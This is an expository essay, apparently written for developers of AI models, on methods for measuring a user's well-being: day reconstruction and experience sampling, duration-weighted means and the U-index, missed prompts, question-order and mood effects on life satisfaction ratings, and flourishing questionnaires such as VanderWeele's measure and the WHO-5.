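The researchers tried the method on 1,018 employed women and analysed the 909 who had worked on the day they described. This was a convenience sample with an average age of 38. The women described an average of 14.1 episodes, lasting about an hour each, and took 45 to 75 minutes to finish. In the results below, positive feeling is the average of three ratings (happy, warm or friendly, enjoying myself) and negative feeling is the average of six, including frustrated, worried and depressed.

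| Activity | Positive feeling | Negative feeling | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 4.59 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Watching television | 4.19 | 0.58 | 2.2 |
| Looking after own children | 3.86 | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Computer, email and internet | 3.81 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| Working | 3.62 | 0.97 | 6.9 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 0.89 | 1.6 |

The low score for childcare is surprising, because people who rate activities in general put time with their children at the top. Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues attribute the difference to how the question is asked. A parent who says she enjoys her children in general may remember a struggle over bedtime when she thinks about last night. General questions about an assistant ("Do you enjoy talking to it?") could mislead in the same way.

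Feelings depended heavily on the immediate situation. Women under constant time pressure rated their enjoyment of work at 2.88, compared with 3.96 for women under none, but the two groups enjoyed their time at home equally. Sleep quality made a large difference to enjoyment at home, but household income made little, and its correlation with net affect (positive minus negative feeling) was only 0.05. An assistant that helps a user sleep better or spend her evenings differently could therefore visibly change these ratings, while helping her get a better-paid job might barely change them unless the job also changes how she spends her days.

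An hour-long questionnaire is too long to give anyone every day. *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being* tested a version that took at most 15 minutes on 1,560 adults in and around Jodhpur, India. Each person described only part of the previous day, then completed the full version a week later. A developer could ask one user about mornings, afternoons and evenings in rotation, but would miss a bad evening on a day when the questions covered only the morning.

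### How well the two methods agree

Kahneman, Krueger and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experience-sampling study of 179 other people. In both studies, tiredness fell during the morning and rose later, and negative feeling was strongest early in the day. Most people would expect tiredness to rise steadily, so the women in their study were probably remembering the day rather than relying on a general belief about how tiredness changes. But two groups can show the same daily pattern even if their method gets many individual days wrong.

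Schneider and colleagues used experience sampling and day reconstruction on the same people. Average happiness and sadness from one day's reconstruction correlated at 0.74 or more with the averages from a week of experience sampling. A single rating each evening correlated at 0.95 or more with the week's averages. Agreement on how much a person's feelings varied was weaker, at 0.68 or more for the evening ratings and between 0.38 and 0.54 for day reconstruction. These correlations all compare different people, so they mainly show that the methods agree on who is generally happier and, less well, on whose moods change most.

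The most relevant test for a single user is *A Direct Comparison of the Day Reconstruction Method* (Lucas, Wallsworth and colleagues, 2020), which used both experience sampling and day reconstruction to ask about the same moments. The methods agreed well on average feeling in a given type of situation, but Lucas and colleagues describe the agreement on how one person's feelings differed from moment to moment as "quite low". They also found preliminary evidence that reconstructed ratings depend more than in-the-moment ratings on how pleasant people expect a situation to be.

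Work may be an example of that influence. Biskup, Kaplan and colleagues (2019), in *Just how miserable is work?*, pooled 59 studies and found no overall difference in positive feeling between work and the rest of life, and slightly more negative feeling at work. Work looked better in studies that asked people at the time than in studies that used day reconstruction. The researchers had predicted this because they expected people looking back to rely more on the idea that work is unpleasant. The two groups of studies may also have differed in other ways, but the result fits what Lucas and colleagues found. If the evening user thinks of the assistant as her refuge, she may remember yesterday's session as more comforting than it was.

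Day reconstruction is a reasonable way to find out how a user spends her time, which experience sampling does badly. To learn whether she feels better during a session than an hour later, the developer has to ask her at both times.

### One score for a whole day

The usual summary is the duration-weighted mean, which counts each episode's rating in proportion to its length:

M = Σdᵢaᵢ / Σdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the length of episode i and aᵢ is its rating. The formula gives total utility divided by time. Dividing by time can hide the harm of prolonging a single unpleasant conversation, but this matters little over a whole waking day, because the day's length hardly changes. Ratings from random prompts need no explicit weights, because longer episodes receive more prompts.

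On a hypothetical day, the evening user spends 480 minutes working at a rating of 3.0, 60 minutes with the assistant at 4.5, and 120 minutes with friends at 5.0. Her time-weighted mean is (1,440 + 270 + 600)/660 = 3.5. The unweighted average of the three ratings would be 4.17, which is too high because it counts one hour with the assistant as heavily as eight hours of work.

| Day | Work | Assistant | Friends | Session score | Mean for the day |
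|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 480 min | 60 min | 120 min | 4.5 | 3.50 |
| Extra hour taken from friends | 480 min | 120 min | 60 min | 4.5 | 3.45 |
| Extra hour taken from work | 420 min | 120 min | 120 min | 4.5 | 3.64 |

The extra hour makes the day slightly worse if it replaces time with friends and better if it replaces work. The session score is 4.5 in every case, so a developer who samples only around the sessions can't distinguish these days. The developer may even conclude that the user is benefiting more, because she spends twice as long with the assistant and still rates it highly. A loss of 0.05 would be hard to detect in one day's ratings, but it could continue for months, and it doesn't include any effect of the lost time on her friendships.

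Both the mean and the comparison treat the gap between 3 and 4 as equal to the gap between 4 and 5. *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being* (Kahneman and Krueger, 2006) proposes a measure that avoids this assumption, called the U-index. It is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state, defined as one in which her strongest feeling is negative.

On a worse day of the same length, frustration might be the evening user's strongest feeling for 90 minutes of work. In her hour with the assistant, she rates worry at 5 and warmth at 3. Her U-index is (90 + 60)/660, or 23%. If the assistant lowers her worry to 4, the U-index stays at 23% because worry is still her strongest feeling. If it lowers her worry to 2, the index falls to 90/660, or 14%.

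The U-index would also stay the same if she started rating every feeling one point higher, since the order of the feelings would not change. This makes it useful for following someone whose use of the scale may drift. But it counts a mildly irritating hour the same as an hour of despair. By this measure, a runner who struggles through most of a marathon and finishes elated has a bad day, even if she calls it a good one. In *Rejoinder*, Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues told critics that they had not tried to measure every aspect of well-being.

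*The duration of daily activities* (2022) concludes that how long activities last has no impact on measures of overall well-being, which raises a doubt about weighting feelings by duration. But people may neglect duration when they judge their lives, as they do when they judge single episodes. That would explain the result without giving a reason to ignore duration when adding up feelings. The study's questions are still worth using. Participants rated both how happy and how worthwhile each episode felt, and the second rating captures some of the meaning that ratings of pleasure miss.

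### Missed prompts

People often miss prompts. According to *Compliance Trends in a 14-Week Ecological Momentary Assessment Study*, average response rates in meta-analyses range from 75% to 82%, but rates in individual studies ranged from 9.8% to 100%. Published averages can also overstate how often people respond, because some studies exclude participants who answered too few prompts. In *Participant Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment in Movement Behavior Research*, a review of studies of young people, 13 of 48 studies had dropped some participants from their analyses, often for this reason.

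The evidence is mixed on whether asking less often raises response rates. The same review found average response rates of 91% for daily diaries and 77% for several prompts a day. *Compliance in Ambulatory Assessment Studies* (2021), which covered 488 studies, also found lower response rates in studies with more total prompts and more days. But *Study Features and Response Compliance in Ecological Momentary Assessment Research*, a meta-analysis of 477 articles, found that the number of prompts made no difference, while payment improved response. *Compliance With Ecological Momentary Assessment Among Patients With Cancer* also found no link between response rates and prompts per day, questionnaire length or study length.

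Comparisons between studies can't settle this, because researchers who ask for more may also pay more or recruit more motivated volunteers. For an assistant, a bigger problem is that the studies are short. The cancer studies lasted between 6 and 42 days, and the typical study in the 477 articles lasted a week. A user who willingly answers six prompts a day for a week may well stop by the third month.

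Which prompts she misses matters more than how many. The procedure itself causes some gaps. Schneider and colleagues sensibly told participants not to answer while driving, but commuting was rated lowest for positive feeling of the 16 activities in the 2004 study. For someone who drives to work, experience sampling will leave out one of the worst parts of the day. The eight-minute limit similarly excludes meetings, arguments and anything else a person can't interrupt.

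Distress could do the same, and the response rate would not reveal it. Suppose that, of the evening user's 42 prompts in a week, 30 arrive when she feels fairly good (5 on the scale from 0 to 6) and 12 when she feels awful (1). Her true average is 3.86. If she answers 27 of the 30 and 6 of the 12, her response rate is a respectable 79%, but her recorded average is 4.27. The following week she feels the same and again answers 27 of the good prompts, but she answers all 12 of the bad ones. Her recorded average drops to 3.77, so the developer sees a false decline of half a point, which is ten times the effect of the lost hour with friends.

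A developer should therefore leave a missed prompt blank, and not record it as neutral or as the user's usual rating without checking why she missed it. The developer can check whether her ratings just before and after the gap are lower than usual, or ask her in the evening what she was doing at the times she missed, as a short day reconstruction. Neither check is certain to work. For example, someone who felt too bad to answer at six may not want to revisit it at ten. But if the missed prompts cluster around quarrels, the user's recorded average is probably too high.

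### Whether asking changes the answer

Frequently asking people how they feel may also change how they feel. In *A Mixed-Method Investigation Into Measurement Reactivity to the Experience Sampling Method*, Eisele, Vachon and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 151 students to three, six or nine prompts a day for two weeks, with either 30 or 60 questions each time. The students answered 81% of the prompts and received vouchers worth 40 to 80 euros. Their positive feeling declined during the study, while negative feeling and rumination stayed level on average. The number of prompts did not detectably affect these trends.

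The study had no unprompted group to show whether the students' mood would have declined anyway. The researchers started equal numbers from each condition on each weekday, but approaching exams, for example, could still have affected everyone. The lack of a difference between three and nine prompts a day is mildly reassuring, but three may already be enough to have an effect.

The students' ratings of every feeling also varied less from one moment to the next as time went on, and they completed the questionnaires faster. This could mean that people settle into a consistent use of the scale, which would be harmless, or that they get bored and give similar answers each time. Boredom should weaken the link between a person's reported mood and the events around her. Eisele and colleagues found a weaker link between pleasant events and positive feeling by the end, but no such change for negative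 feeling, so the evidence for boredom is mixed.

Either explanation creates a problem for a developer who starts collecting ratings on the day a new version of the assistant is released. Positive feeling may drift down for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and mood swings may look smaller because the user has stopped using the ends of the scale. Starting a week or two before the release would be safer, but it won't remove the drift for everyone, because trends differed considerably between students. Eisele and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which frequent reporting was associated with falling happiness among people high in depression or neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotion) and with rising happiness among others. They did not find this pattern in their own data, but a developer whose users include people in distress should watch for it.

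### Whether people know how they feel

Asking people about their feelings as they have them removes errors of memory, but the philosopher Daniel Haybron has argued that people can misjudge even their current feelings. A mild, constant anxiety may affect a whole day without being noticed, much as someone may notice a refrigerator's hum only when it stops. A person can also live with tension for so long that she calls it normal. If Haybron is right, the evening user could answer every prompt honestly and still miss much of what is wrong.

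The ratings clearly contain information. In the 2004 study, women who slept six hours or less a night reported more tiredness at every hour of the day than women who slept seven or more. So people notice some of their states, but tiredness is much easier to notice than background anxiety. Asking about specific feelings, such as tension or worry, helps because people can easily overlook them when asked "How good do you feel?"

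If she always overlooks the same amount of anxiety, her own trend will still be accurate. But an assistant that talks to her about her feelings every night could change how much she notices. If she became better at recognising tension, she might report more of it, and her score would fall even though she was no tenser than before. It is hard to tell whether asking questions alone has this effect. Some of the students whom Eisele and colleagues interviewed said that they had become more aware of their emotions, but ratings of emotional awareness declined over the two weeks.

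Haybron's argument is a reason to treat the user's ratings as fallible evidence, and to take notice when she says she is fine but a friend says she seems tense. It doesn't provide a better measure, however. A heart-rate monitor can't replace her reports until someone has shown that heart rate tracks how she feels, and the evidence for that would normally include her reports.

### Inferring mood from phones and chats

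Answering prompts for months is a burden, so developers have reason to infer mood from data that already exist. A phone can record movement, sleep times and calls, and an assistant has the text of every conversation. Developers usually collect mood ratings for a while, train a model to predict them from the other data, and then stop asking. Any faults in the ratings carry over to the model. If the user skipped prompts when she felt worst, the model will have few examples of those moments to learn from.

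A model can also be accurate across many people without tracking how any one of them changes. Suppose one user is in a low mood on 90% of days and another on 10%. A model that labels every day low for the first user and no day low for the second will be right 90% of the time without detecting a change in either. The evening user's developer should instead train the model on her early weeks, test it on her later ones, and check that it does better than a rule that always predicts her usual mood. The developer should then look at the results for each user, because the average can look good even if the predictions are worthless for many users.

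Outsiders have limited means to run such tests. Siepe and colleagues collected 60 open datasets, and only ten include data that phones or wearables recorded automatically. They also mention that device management, data handling and privacy make such data difficult to collect. A user who agrees to rate her mood six times a day has not agreed to let a developer track her movements or search her messages for signs of distress.

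Chat text is also a flawed measure of mood because it misses the times when the user isn't using the assistant, as ratings collected around sessions do. If she opens it mainly after quarrels, her messages will make her life look worse than it is. Her wording also depends on the assistant's replies, so a more cheerful assistant may draw more cheerful messages from her even if she feels no better.

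Until a model has passed the test on her own later ratings, it is safer to use phone data to help explain why some ratings are missing. With her permission, the phone could record that she was driving when a prompt expired, or that she missed most of her prompts after nights when she slept badly. The developer still wouldn't know how she felt at those times, but could ask her that evening.

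## Asking for a life satisfaction rating

Mood prompts don't ask users what they think of their lives as a whole. A life satisfaction question does, and it takes a few seconds to answer. But psychologists have argued since the 1980s about whether people answer it with a considered view of their lives or with whatever is on their minds at the time.

### The main instruments

The psychologist Ed Diener and colleagues published the best-known life satisfaction questionnaire in 1985. In *Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2024), a current English version, a person rates her agreement with five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first is "In most ways my life is close to my ideal." The next three are that the conditions of her life are excellent, that she is satisfied with her life, and that she has so far got the important things she wants. The last is "If I could live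 my life over, I would change almost nothing."

Adding up the ratings gives a score from 5 to 35. PsyToolkit's *Satisfaction with life*, an online version, divides the scores into bands.

| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| 31–35 | Extremely satisfied |
| 26–30 | Satisfied |
| 21–25 | Slightly satisfied |
| 20 | Neutral |
| 15–19 | Slightly dissatisfied |
| 10–14 | Dissatisfied |
| 5–9 | Extremely dissatisfied |

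If the evening user answers 5, 4, 5, 3 and 3, she scores 20. One more point on any statement would make her "slightly satisfied", so a developer should track the score and ignore the label. The last two statements cover her whole past, so one good month is unlikely to change her answers to them much.

The Cantril ladder is a single question that the polling company Gallup asks around the world. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top represents "the best possible life for you" and the bottom the worst (wording as quoted by Lund University). They then report which step they stand on now.

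The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose guidelines many national statistics offices follow, prefers a plainer question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer on a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"). In the latest edition of the guidelines, the OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) makes this the question to keep if a survey has room for only one. The phrase "these days" is meant to elicit a judgement of life, not a report of current emotion. Answers of 4 or below count as low life satisfaction. An annex, OECD (2025), explains that the new edition dropped alternative ways of asking about life satisfaction to reduce redundancy, and its life evaluation questions now include neither the ladder nor the five-item scale.

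The OECD wants survey designers to use the exact wording and put the question near the start, after neutral items such as age. The question should not follow anything that stirs strong emotions or suggests a way of judging one's life, such as questions about health or money. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) also rules out one household member answering for another. An assistant that estimates a user's life satisfaction from her messages is doing much the same thing.

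### How people arrive at a number

Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, argued that people construct answers to life satisfaction questions on the spot rather than look up stored ones. In their model, someone judging her life as a whole often just consults her mood, because reviewing everything that matters would be a lot of work. If her mood is unremarkable, or she has a reason to discount it, she recalls some facts about her life and compares them with a standard. She then fits her judgement to the scale and may adjust it before reporting it.

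People rarely gather all the relevant facts. They stop once they have enough to feel reasonably sure, so the facts that come to mind first count the most. Some come to mind because of something recent, such as the previous question, and others because the person thinks about them all the time. Someone in the middle of a divorce will consider her marriage whether or not the survey has mentioned it.

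The same fact can raise or lower the rating, depending on how the person uses it. In one experiment, Strack, Schwarz and a colleague asked people to recall three good or three bad events, then rate their lives on a scale from 1 to 11. People who recalled recent events gave higher ratings after good ones (8.9) than after bad ones (7.1). People who recalled events at least five years old gave lower ratings after good ones (7.5) than after bad ones (8.5). Apparently people treated recent events as part of their present lives and compared those lives with the old events. By this logic, a painful break-up could lower the evening user's rating this month and raise it in five years.

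Other people or the questionnaire itself can also provide the standard for comparison. In another study, people reported how much television they watched by choosing from a list of durations. When the list made their viewing look above average, they were less satisfied with their leisure time.

People may also adjust their answers depending on who will hear them. Respondents reported higher well-being to an interviewer than on a questionnaire they filled in alone, but not when the interviewer was severely disabled. Schwarz and Strack think respondents hesitated to tell someone in an unfortunate condition how good their own lives were.

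*What do Subjective Well-Being Judgments Mean?*, however, treats the idea that answers are highly malleable as one extreme. It also doubts the opposite idea, that people carefully combine many comparisons, because people usually look for an efficient way to decide. The evening user might remember what she answered last month, and her ratings would then be steady partly because she was repeating herself.

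### The order of questions

In 1988, Strack, Martin and Schwarz reported the most famous order effect. When students rated their life satisfaction before reporting how often they went on dates, the two answers were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation was 0.66. Schwarz, Strack and a colleague then ran a study with questions about marriage, varying what people read and answered before rating their lives.

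| What came before the life satisfaction question | Correlation between marital and life satisfaction |
|---|---|
| No question about marriage | 0.32 |
| A question about marriage | 0.67 |
| Questions about job, leisure and marriage | 0.46 |
| An introduction announcing two questions on well-being, then the one about marriage | 0.18 |

The figure in the last row is low because people in conversation try not to repeat what they have just said. Respondents seem to have taken the general question to be about the rest of their lives. When the researchers explicitly asked about life aside from the marriage, the correlation was similar (0.20).

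*Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes work from 2005 in which Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi could not reproduce the large differences found in earlier studies. Their meta-analysis showed that most studies of question order had found only small ones. They argued that small effects are to be expected, because people already have their health and close relationships in mind when they rate their lives, and a question about local public transport doesn't make it seem relevant to their lives as a whole.

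But the economist Angus Deaton did find a sizeable order effect in a large Gallup survey. Americans reported moderately lower life satisfaction when they had just been asked about politics. The effect disappeared when the survey first asked a question that turned their attention back to their own lives. So the OECD's advice on placement is still sensible, even though the dating study greatly overstated the usual risk.

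### Mood and weather

Schwarz and Gerald Clore reported two experiments in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In one, 61 undergraduates wrote vivid descriptions of a recent happy or sad event. In the other, the researchers interviewed 84 people by telephone on sunny or rainy days. People in a better mood reported being more satisfied with their lives. But people called on rainy days reported being about as satisfied as those called on sunny days if the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" The question did not change people's mood, but it gave them a reason not to treat their mood as evidence about their lives.

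Lucas gives two reasons to distrust experiments of this kind. They were tiny, averaging 11 people per condition, and they reported implausibly large effects, typically between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations. Suppose a sad memory lowers mood by 1 standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood moves the life satisfaction rating by 0.4 standard deviations. The memory would then lower the rating through mood by only 0.4 standard deviations, much less than the experiments found.

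Larger studies support his suspicion. Lucas and Lawless examined almost a million Americans in 2013 and found no evidence that the weather on the day systematically affected life satisfaction. The weather may have little influence on mood, so this alone doesn't rule out an effect of mood. But Yap and colleagues manipulated mood in nine replications of 118 to 401 people each, and found an average effect of about 0.15 standard deviations, less than a tenth of the original average. Michael Eid and Diener followed people for three months and found that their moods fluctuated considerably while their life satisfaction did not.

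Lucas took part in several of these replications, so his review partly covers his own work. *The Cornerstone of Research on Subjective Well-Being* similarly concludes that mood effects are generally minimal, if not nil, but still worth noting. *A Critical Review of Schwarz and Strack's (1999) "Reports of Subjective Well-Being"*, on Schimmack's blog Replication Index, is harsher and accuses the two of citing evidence selectively.

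A mood effect of 0.15 standard deviations hardly matters in a national survey, where good and bad moods largely cancel out, but it can matter for one user. If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points across users, the effect is 0.3 points. In the earlier example, the evening user's true satisfaction varies with a standard deviation of half a point, so mood could move her rating by more than half as much as a typical real change does.

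### Attention to one part of life

People tend to overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about, a mistake that David Schkade and Kahneman called the focusing illusion. In a 1998 study, they found that students in the American Midwest and southern California were about equally satisfied with their own lives, but both groups expected someone like themselves to be more satisfied in California. Comparing the two regions drew the students' attention to differences such as climate, which mattered little when they judged their own lives.

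The study shows an error people make when judging other people's lives. If attention affected ratings of one's own life as strongly, asking about dating or marriage first should reliably change those ratings a lot, and it usually doesn't. But those experiments tested a single question, not ninety conversations about a partner. Months of discussion could make the relationship weigh more in the evening user's view of her life, or it may already weigh so much that the conversations add nothing. Surveys can't show which is true of her.

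### What the ladder brings to mind

August Nilsson and colleagues tested the Cantril ladder in an experiment that Lund University described in 2024. They asked roughly 1,500 British adults to explain what the top of the scale meant to them. With the original wording, 17.3% of the words they used concerned power or money. Removing the ladder image cut that share by more than a third, and also removing the words "top" and "bottom" cut it by more than half. The ladder wording therefore led people to mention power and money more, though most of their words still concerned other things.

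This emphasis could change which kind of help appears to work. A promotion might raise her ladder score more than repairing a friendship that matters just as much to her. The plain satisfaction question avoids the image of a hierarchy, which is a good reason to prefer it, although people may still think about money when they answer.

The researchers also asked which step people would like to be on. Fewer than a third chose the top step, and even with the other wordings, fewer than half chose 10. A developer who treats 10 as every user's goal would push many of them past the level they want.

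### What the measure does well

A life satisfaction rating lets people judge their lives by their own criteria, and Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) defends it on this ground. Lucas similarly points out that some people would accept a less close relationship in return for a successful career, while others would do the opposite. An average of mood ratings can't reflect that difference in values, and neither can a questionnaire that gives every part of life a fixed weight.

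The question also covers the user's whole life. If the evening user leaves her partner, she may be lonelier, freer, poorer and closer to her sister. She is better placed than the developer to weigh these changes against each other.

Life satisfaction ratings contain information about well-being. People's reports of their own well-being correlate at 0.42 on average with reports by others who know them, and low life satisfaction predicts suicidal behaviour. Lucas also cites research in large samples where a single question predicted other outcomes about as well as longer scales did. But all these findings compare different people, so they give weaker support for using the question to track one person over time.

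### Why it gives an assistant little to learn from

The stability that Eid and Diener found reassures survey researchers, but it is a problem for developers. If life satisfaction barely moves over three months, a developer can seldom use it to tell whether last month's change to the assistant helped. The question's within-person reliability determines how much of the remaining movement is real change rather than measurement error.

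Most of what affects the rating is also beyond the assistant's influence. Schwarz and Strack report that most objective circumstances each explain less than 5% of the differences between people in reported well-being, and that a dozen areas of life together explain no more than 10%. They attribute this partly to how people form their answers, while critics of their model would put more weight on personality. Either way, an assistant that improves one part of someone's life would probably have only a small effect on her rating.

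Suppose the true effect is 0.1 points and ratings have a standard deviation of 2. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial that compares average ratings once would need

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (2/0.1)² ≈ 6,300

users in each group. Taking account of each user's earlier ratings would reduce this number. A large company could run such a trial to evaluate an assistant, but the calculation offers no way to detect an effect of that size in the evening user alone.

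Adaptation makes the problem worse. As people get used to a lasting change in their lives, their ratings can drift back towards the earlier level. One reason is that their standards change. Schwarz and Strack note that people who rise socially may start comparing themselves with a more successful group and become less satisfied although their circumstances have improved. Several researchers gave a similar explanation for why women's progress at work had not made them more satisfied. They argued that as women's position improved, it became more legitimate for them to compare themselves with men, who were still doing better.

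Suppose the evening user rates her life at 6 while she is with her partner, 4 in the month after she leaves him, and 6 a year later. A developer who compares the first rating with the last will conclude that leaving made no difference. Yet she may now sleep well and see her friends every week, and her rating may not reflect this because she takes both for granted. Losses can go unrecorded in the same way. If she had stayed and gradually come to expect less of him, her rating might also have returned to 6.

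Mood ratings from the same period can help distinguish these cases, since better evenings may show up in them even after her overall judgement has settled. The OECD also offers a question about how satisfied the person was with her life a year ago. If the evening user now rates her life a year ago at 3, but rated it 6 at the time, either her memory or her standard has changed. A changed standard, which is a form of response shift, would mean that her two ratings of 6 don't measure the same thing.

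### Asking after a warm conversation

The end of a conversation is close to the worst time for an assistant to ask about life satisfaction, even though the user is already there and willing to talk. Suppose the evening user has spent an hour describing a quarrel and has ended up laughing about it, and the assistant then asks her for a number from 0 to 10. The conversation has stirred her emotions and steered her attention to one part of her life, both of which the OECD warns against.

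Her good mood may raise the rating a little. The effect of the topic is harder to predict. She may give the relationship extra weight because it is fresh in her mind, or leave it out because she has just spent an hour telling the assistant about it.

The assistant's own questions could also affect the rating. In two of the early experiments, people who vividly described how a past event had unfolded gave lower ratings if the event was bad than if it was good. Among people who explained why the event had happened, the pattern was reversed. An assistant that asks "What happened next?" might therefore get a different rating from one that asks "Why do you think he said that?" These were small studies of a kind that has replicated poorly, so a developer should treat this as a possibility to test.

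She may also want to please the assistant. The OECD reports that people give higher ratings by telephone than in person, and that web ratings are mostly lower than those from either kind of interview. A chat is on a screen, like a web survey, but the assistant responds to her answer, as an interviewer would. Ratings from a chat and a plain form should not go into the same trend until someone has compared them.

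A constant lift would not affect her trend, but the lift may change when the developer changes the assistant. Suppose the old version lifts ratings by 0.1 points at the end of a conversation and a warmer new version lifts them by 0.3. The new version will appear to have improved users' lives by 0.2 points, twice the real effect in the trial above, even if nobody's life has changed. Adding more users would not correct this error, and would make the false result look more certain.

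The developer can avoid much of this by sending the question outside the chat, on a plain form, at a fixed time such as Sunday morning, with the OECD's wording and a neutral question before it. To measure how much a conversation distorts the answer, the developer can randomly ask some users just before a session and others just after. With about 700 users in each group, the developer would detect a gap of 0.3 points 80% of the time. On Sunday morning, the evening user may still be in the mood that Saturday's conversation left her in, so it is worth recording when she last used the assistant.

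## Using flourishing scales that score several parts of life

A life satisfaction rating that stays at 6 may mean that little has changed in the evening user's life, or that her health has improved while her friendships have suffered. A flourishing scale can tell these cases apart because she rates each part of her life separately. Researchers have written many such scales. *Flourishing in chronic disease care* reviews several and finds that they differ in content, structure and theory, and that none has become the standard. A developer therefore has to decide which parts of life to ask about and, for a single score, how much each part should count.

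### Four questionnaires

VanderWeele (2017), in *On the promotion of human flourishing*, objected that many studies look only at narrow outcomes such as income or a single disease. He proposed a short questionnaire with two questions on each domain of flourishing. Sattler, Wilkinson and colleagues (2023), in *A brief measure of complete subjective well-being in Germany*, translated it and analysed the answers of 13,268 adults. The last column below gives Cronbach's alpha from their data. It measures how strongly people's answers to a domain's two questions correlate, with a maximum of 1.

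| Domain | What the two questions cover | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole; usual happiness | 0.86 |
| Mental and physical health | Her own rating of each | 0.72 |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether what she does is worthwhile; whether she understands her purpose in life | 0.80 |
| Character and virtue | Whether she always acts to promote good; whether she can always give up some happiness now for more later | 0.49 |
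| Close social relationships | Whether she is content with her relationships; whether they are as satisfying as she wants | 0.90 |
| Financial and material stability | How often she worries about living expenses; how often she worries about safety, food or housing | 0.91 |

Answers run from 0 to 10 and higher is better, so someone who never worries about her living expenses scores 10 on that question. In a smaller German sample, the 12 questions took 105 seconds on average. The first question is almost identical to the life satisfaction question that the OECD recommends, so a developer gets that rating too. Sattler and colleagues average the answers within each domain and overall, but the scoring instructions in the Council of Independent Colleges' *Flourishing* use the sum, so a person who answers 7 throughout scores 7 overall by the first method and 84 by the second.

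The PERMA-Profiler has 23 questions. The overall score uses fifteen of them, three for each of its five elements. The other eight cover overall happiness, physical health, loneliness and negative emotions. The evening user could report much more loneliness without changing her overall score, so a developer should look at those answers separately.

The psychologist Carol Ryff developed her scales in the 1980s because she thought researchers had concentrated on happiness and neglected how well people function. The scales cover autonomy, environmental mastery (the ability to manage everyday life), good relationships, a sense of purpose, personal growth and self-acceptance. Autonomy matters for a product that gives advice, because someone who has stopped trusting her own judgement could still be happy, healthy and solvent.

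The World Health Organization's WHO-5 is short and covers a definite period, but it doesn't score parts of life separately. People rate how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and found their daily lives interesting. Each answer scores from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time), and multiplying the total by 4 gives a score from 0 to 100. Clinicians commonly treat a score of 50 or less as a reason to check for depression. If the evening user's answers add up to 13, she scores 52. Lowering one answer by one point would put her below the cutoff at 48, so a low score is a reason to find out more, not a diagnosis.

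| Questionnaire | Length | Scoring | Period covered | Practical interval | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VanderWeele's measure | 12 questions, or 10 without finances | Each domain and overall | Life in general | A month or more | Research on populations |
| PERMA-Profiler | 23 questions | Each element and overall | Life in general | A month or more | Measuring the five elements of Martin Seligman's theory |
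| Ryff's scales | 18 to 120 questions, depending on the version | Six separate totals | Life in general | Several months | Testing a theory of psychological functioning |
| WHO-5 | 5 questions | One score | Past two weeks | Two weeks | Primary health care |

Only the WHO-5 specifies an interval in its wording. The intervals for the other scales are rough limits, since a person's general view of her life seldom changes within a few days.

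### Evidence from groups

Researchers have used these questionnaires mostly to compare groups and to study what correlates with well-being across many people. VanderWeele's 12 questions are the core of the Global Flourishing Study, which surveys people in 22 countries every year. *Human Flourishing in Cross Cultural Settings* lists personal reflection as a possible use of the questionnaire, along with informing policy and monitoring societies. But Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, VanderWeele's research group, calls two questions per domain a "crude assessment" and says that every measure of flourishing will be partial.

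The German results suggest that the questions measure roughly what they should. People with more social support scored higher on relationships (a correlation of 0.54), and people with a diagnosed mental illness scored lower on health (−0.38). In a separate sample of 317 adults, the overall score correlated at 0.84 with the PERMA-Profiler's. The two questionnaires would rank people similarly, even though VanderWeele's hardly covers engagement and the PERMA-Profiler's overall score leaves out finances. But Sattler and colleagues did not test whether people's answers are stable over time, which they recommend for later studies. Without such a test, a developer can't tell how much of a two-point drop in one user's score is measurement error.

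Some domains also have problems that matter more when measuring one user than a population. Both character statements contain the word "always", and people's answers to them correlate only weakly. If the evening user realises during her conversations that she has been unfair to her partner, she may rate her character lower, even though realising it is a step towards treating him better.

Answers to the two relationship questions agree closely, partly because both questions ask nearly the same thing, whether the user is content with her relationships. Her score can therefore hold steady if she sees her friends less and comes to expect less of them. *Optimising for Flourishing* makes a similar point about loneliness scores, which may not change when a person spends fewer hours with loved ones or has fewer people to call when she is ill. The user might also count the assistant among her "friendships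 and relationships". A developer can specify relationships with other people, and also ask how many hours she spent with friends or family that week.

The finance questions measure worry about money rather than money itself. In the German data, this domain correlated at 0.44 with being able to save but only 0.04 with household income. The second figure may be too low, because reported incomes ran as high as a million euros a month and a few such extreme answers can mask a real relationship. Still, an assistant that persuaded a user to stop worrying about her rent would raise her score without helping her pay it.

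### Which parts of life to include

VanderWeele chose his first five domains because nearly everyone wants them, and wants them for their own sake. He added financial stability because it helps to sustain the others. The Human Flourishing Program claims that any reasonable account of flourishing would include the five, but not that they cover all of it. This approach makes agreement easier, but it leaves out things that matter a great deal to some people. Sattler and colleagues give the example of communion with God, which many religious people would rank among the most important parts of their lives.

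Researchers who start from VanderWeele's scheme still end up with different lists. *Optimising for Flourishing* proposes six dimensions: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. It drops character as a separate dimension and adds the health of the natural world. The planetary dimension may suit a government assessing a national policy, but a developer is unlikely to learn anything about an assistant by asking one user about biodiversity.

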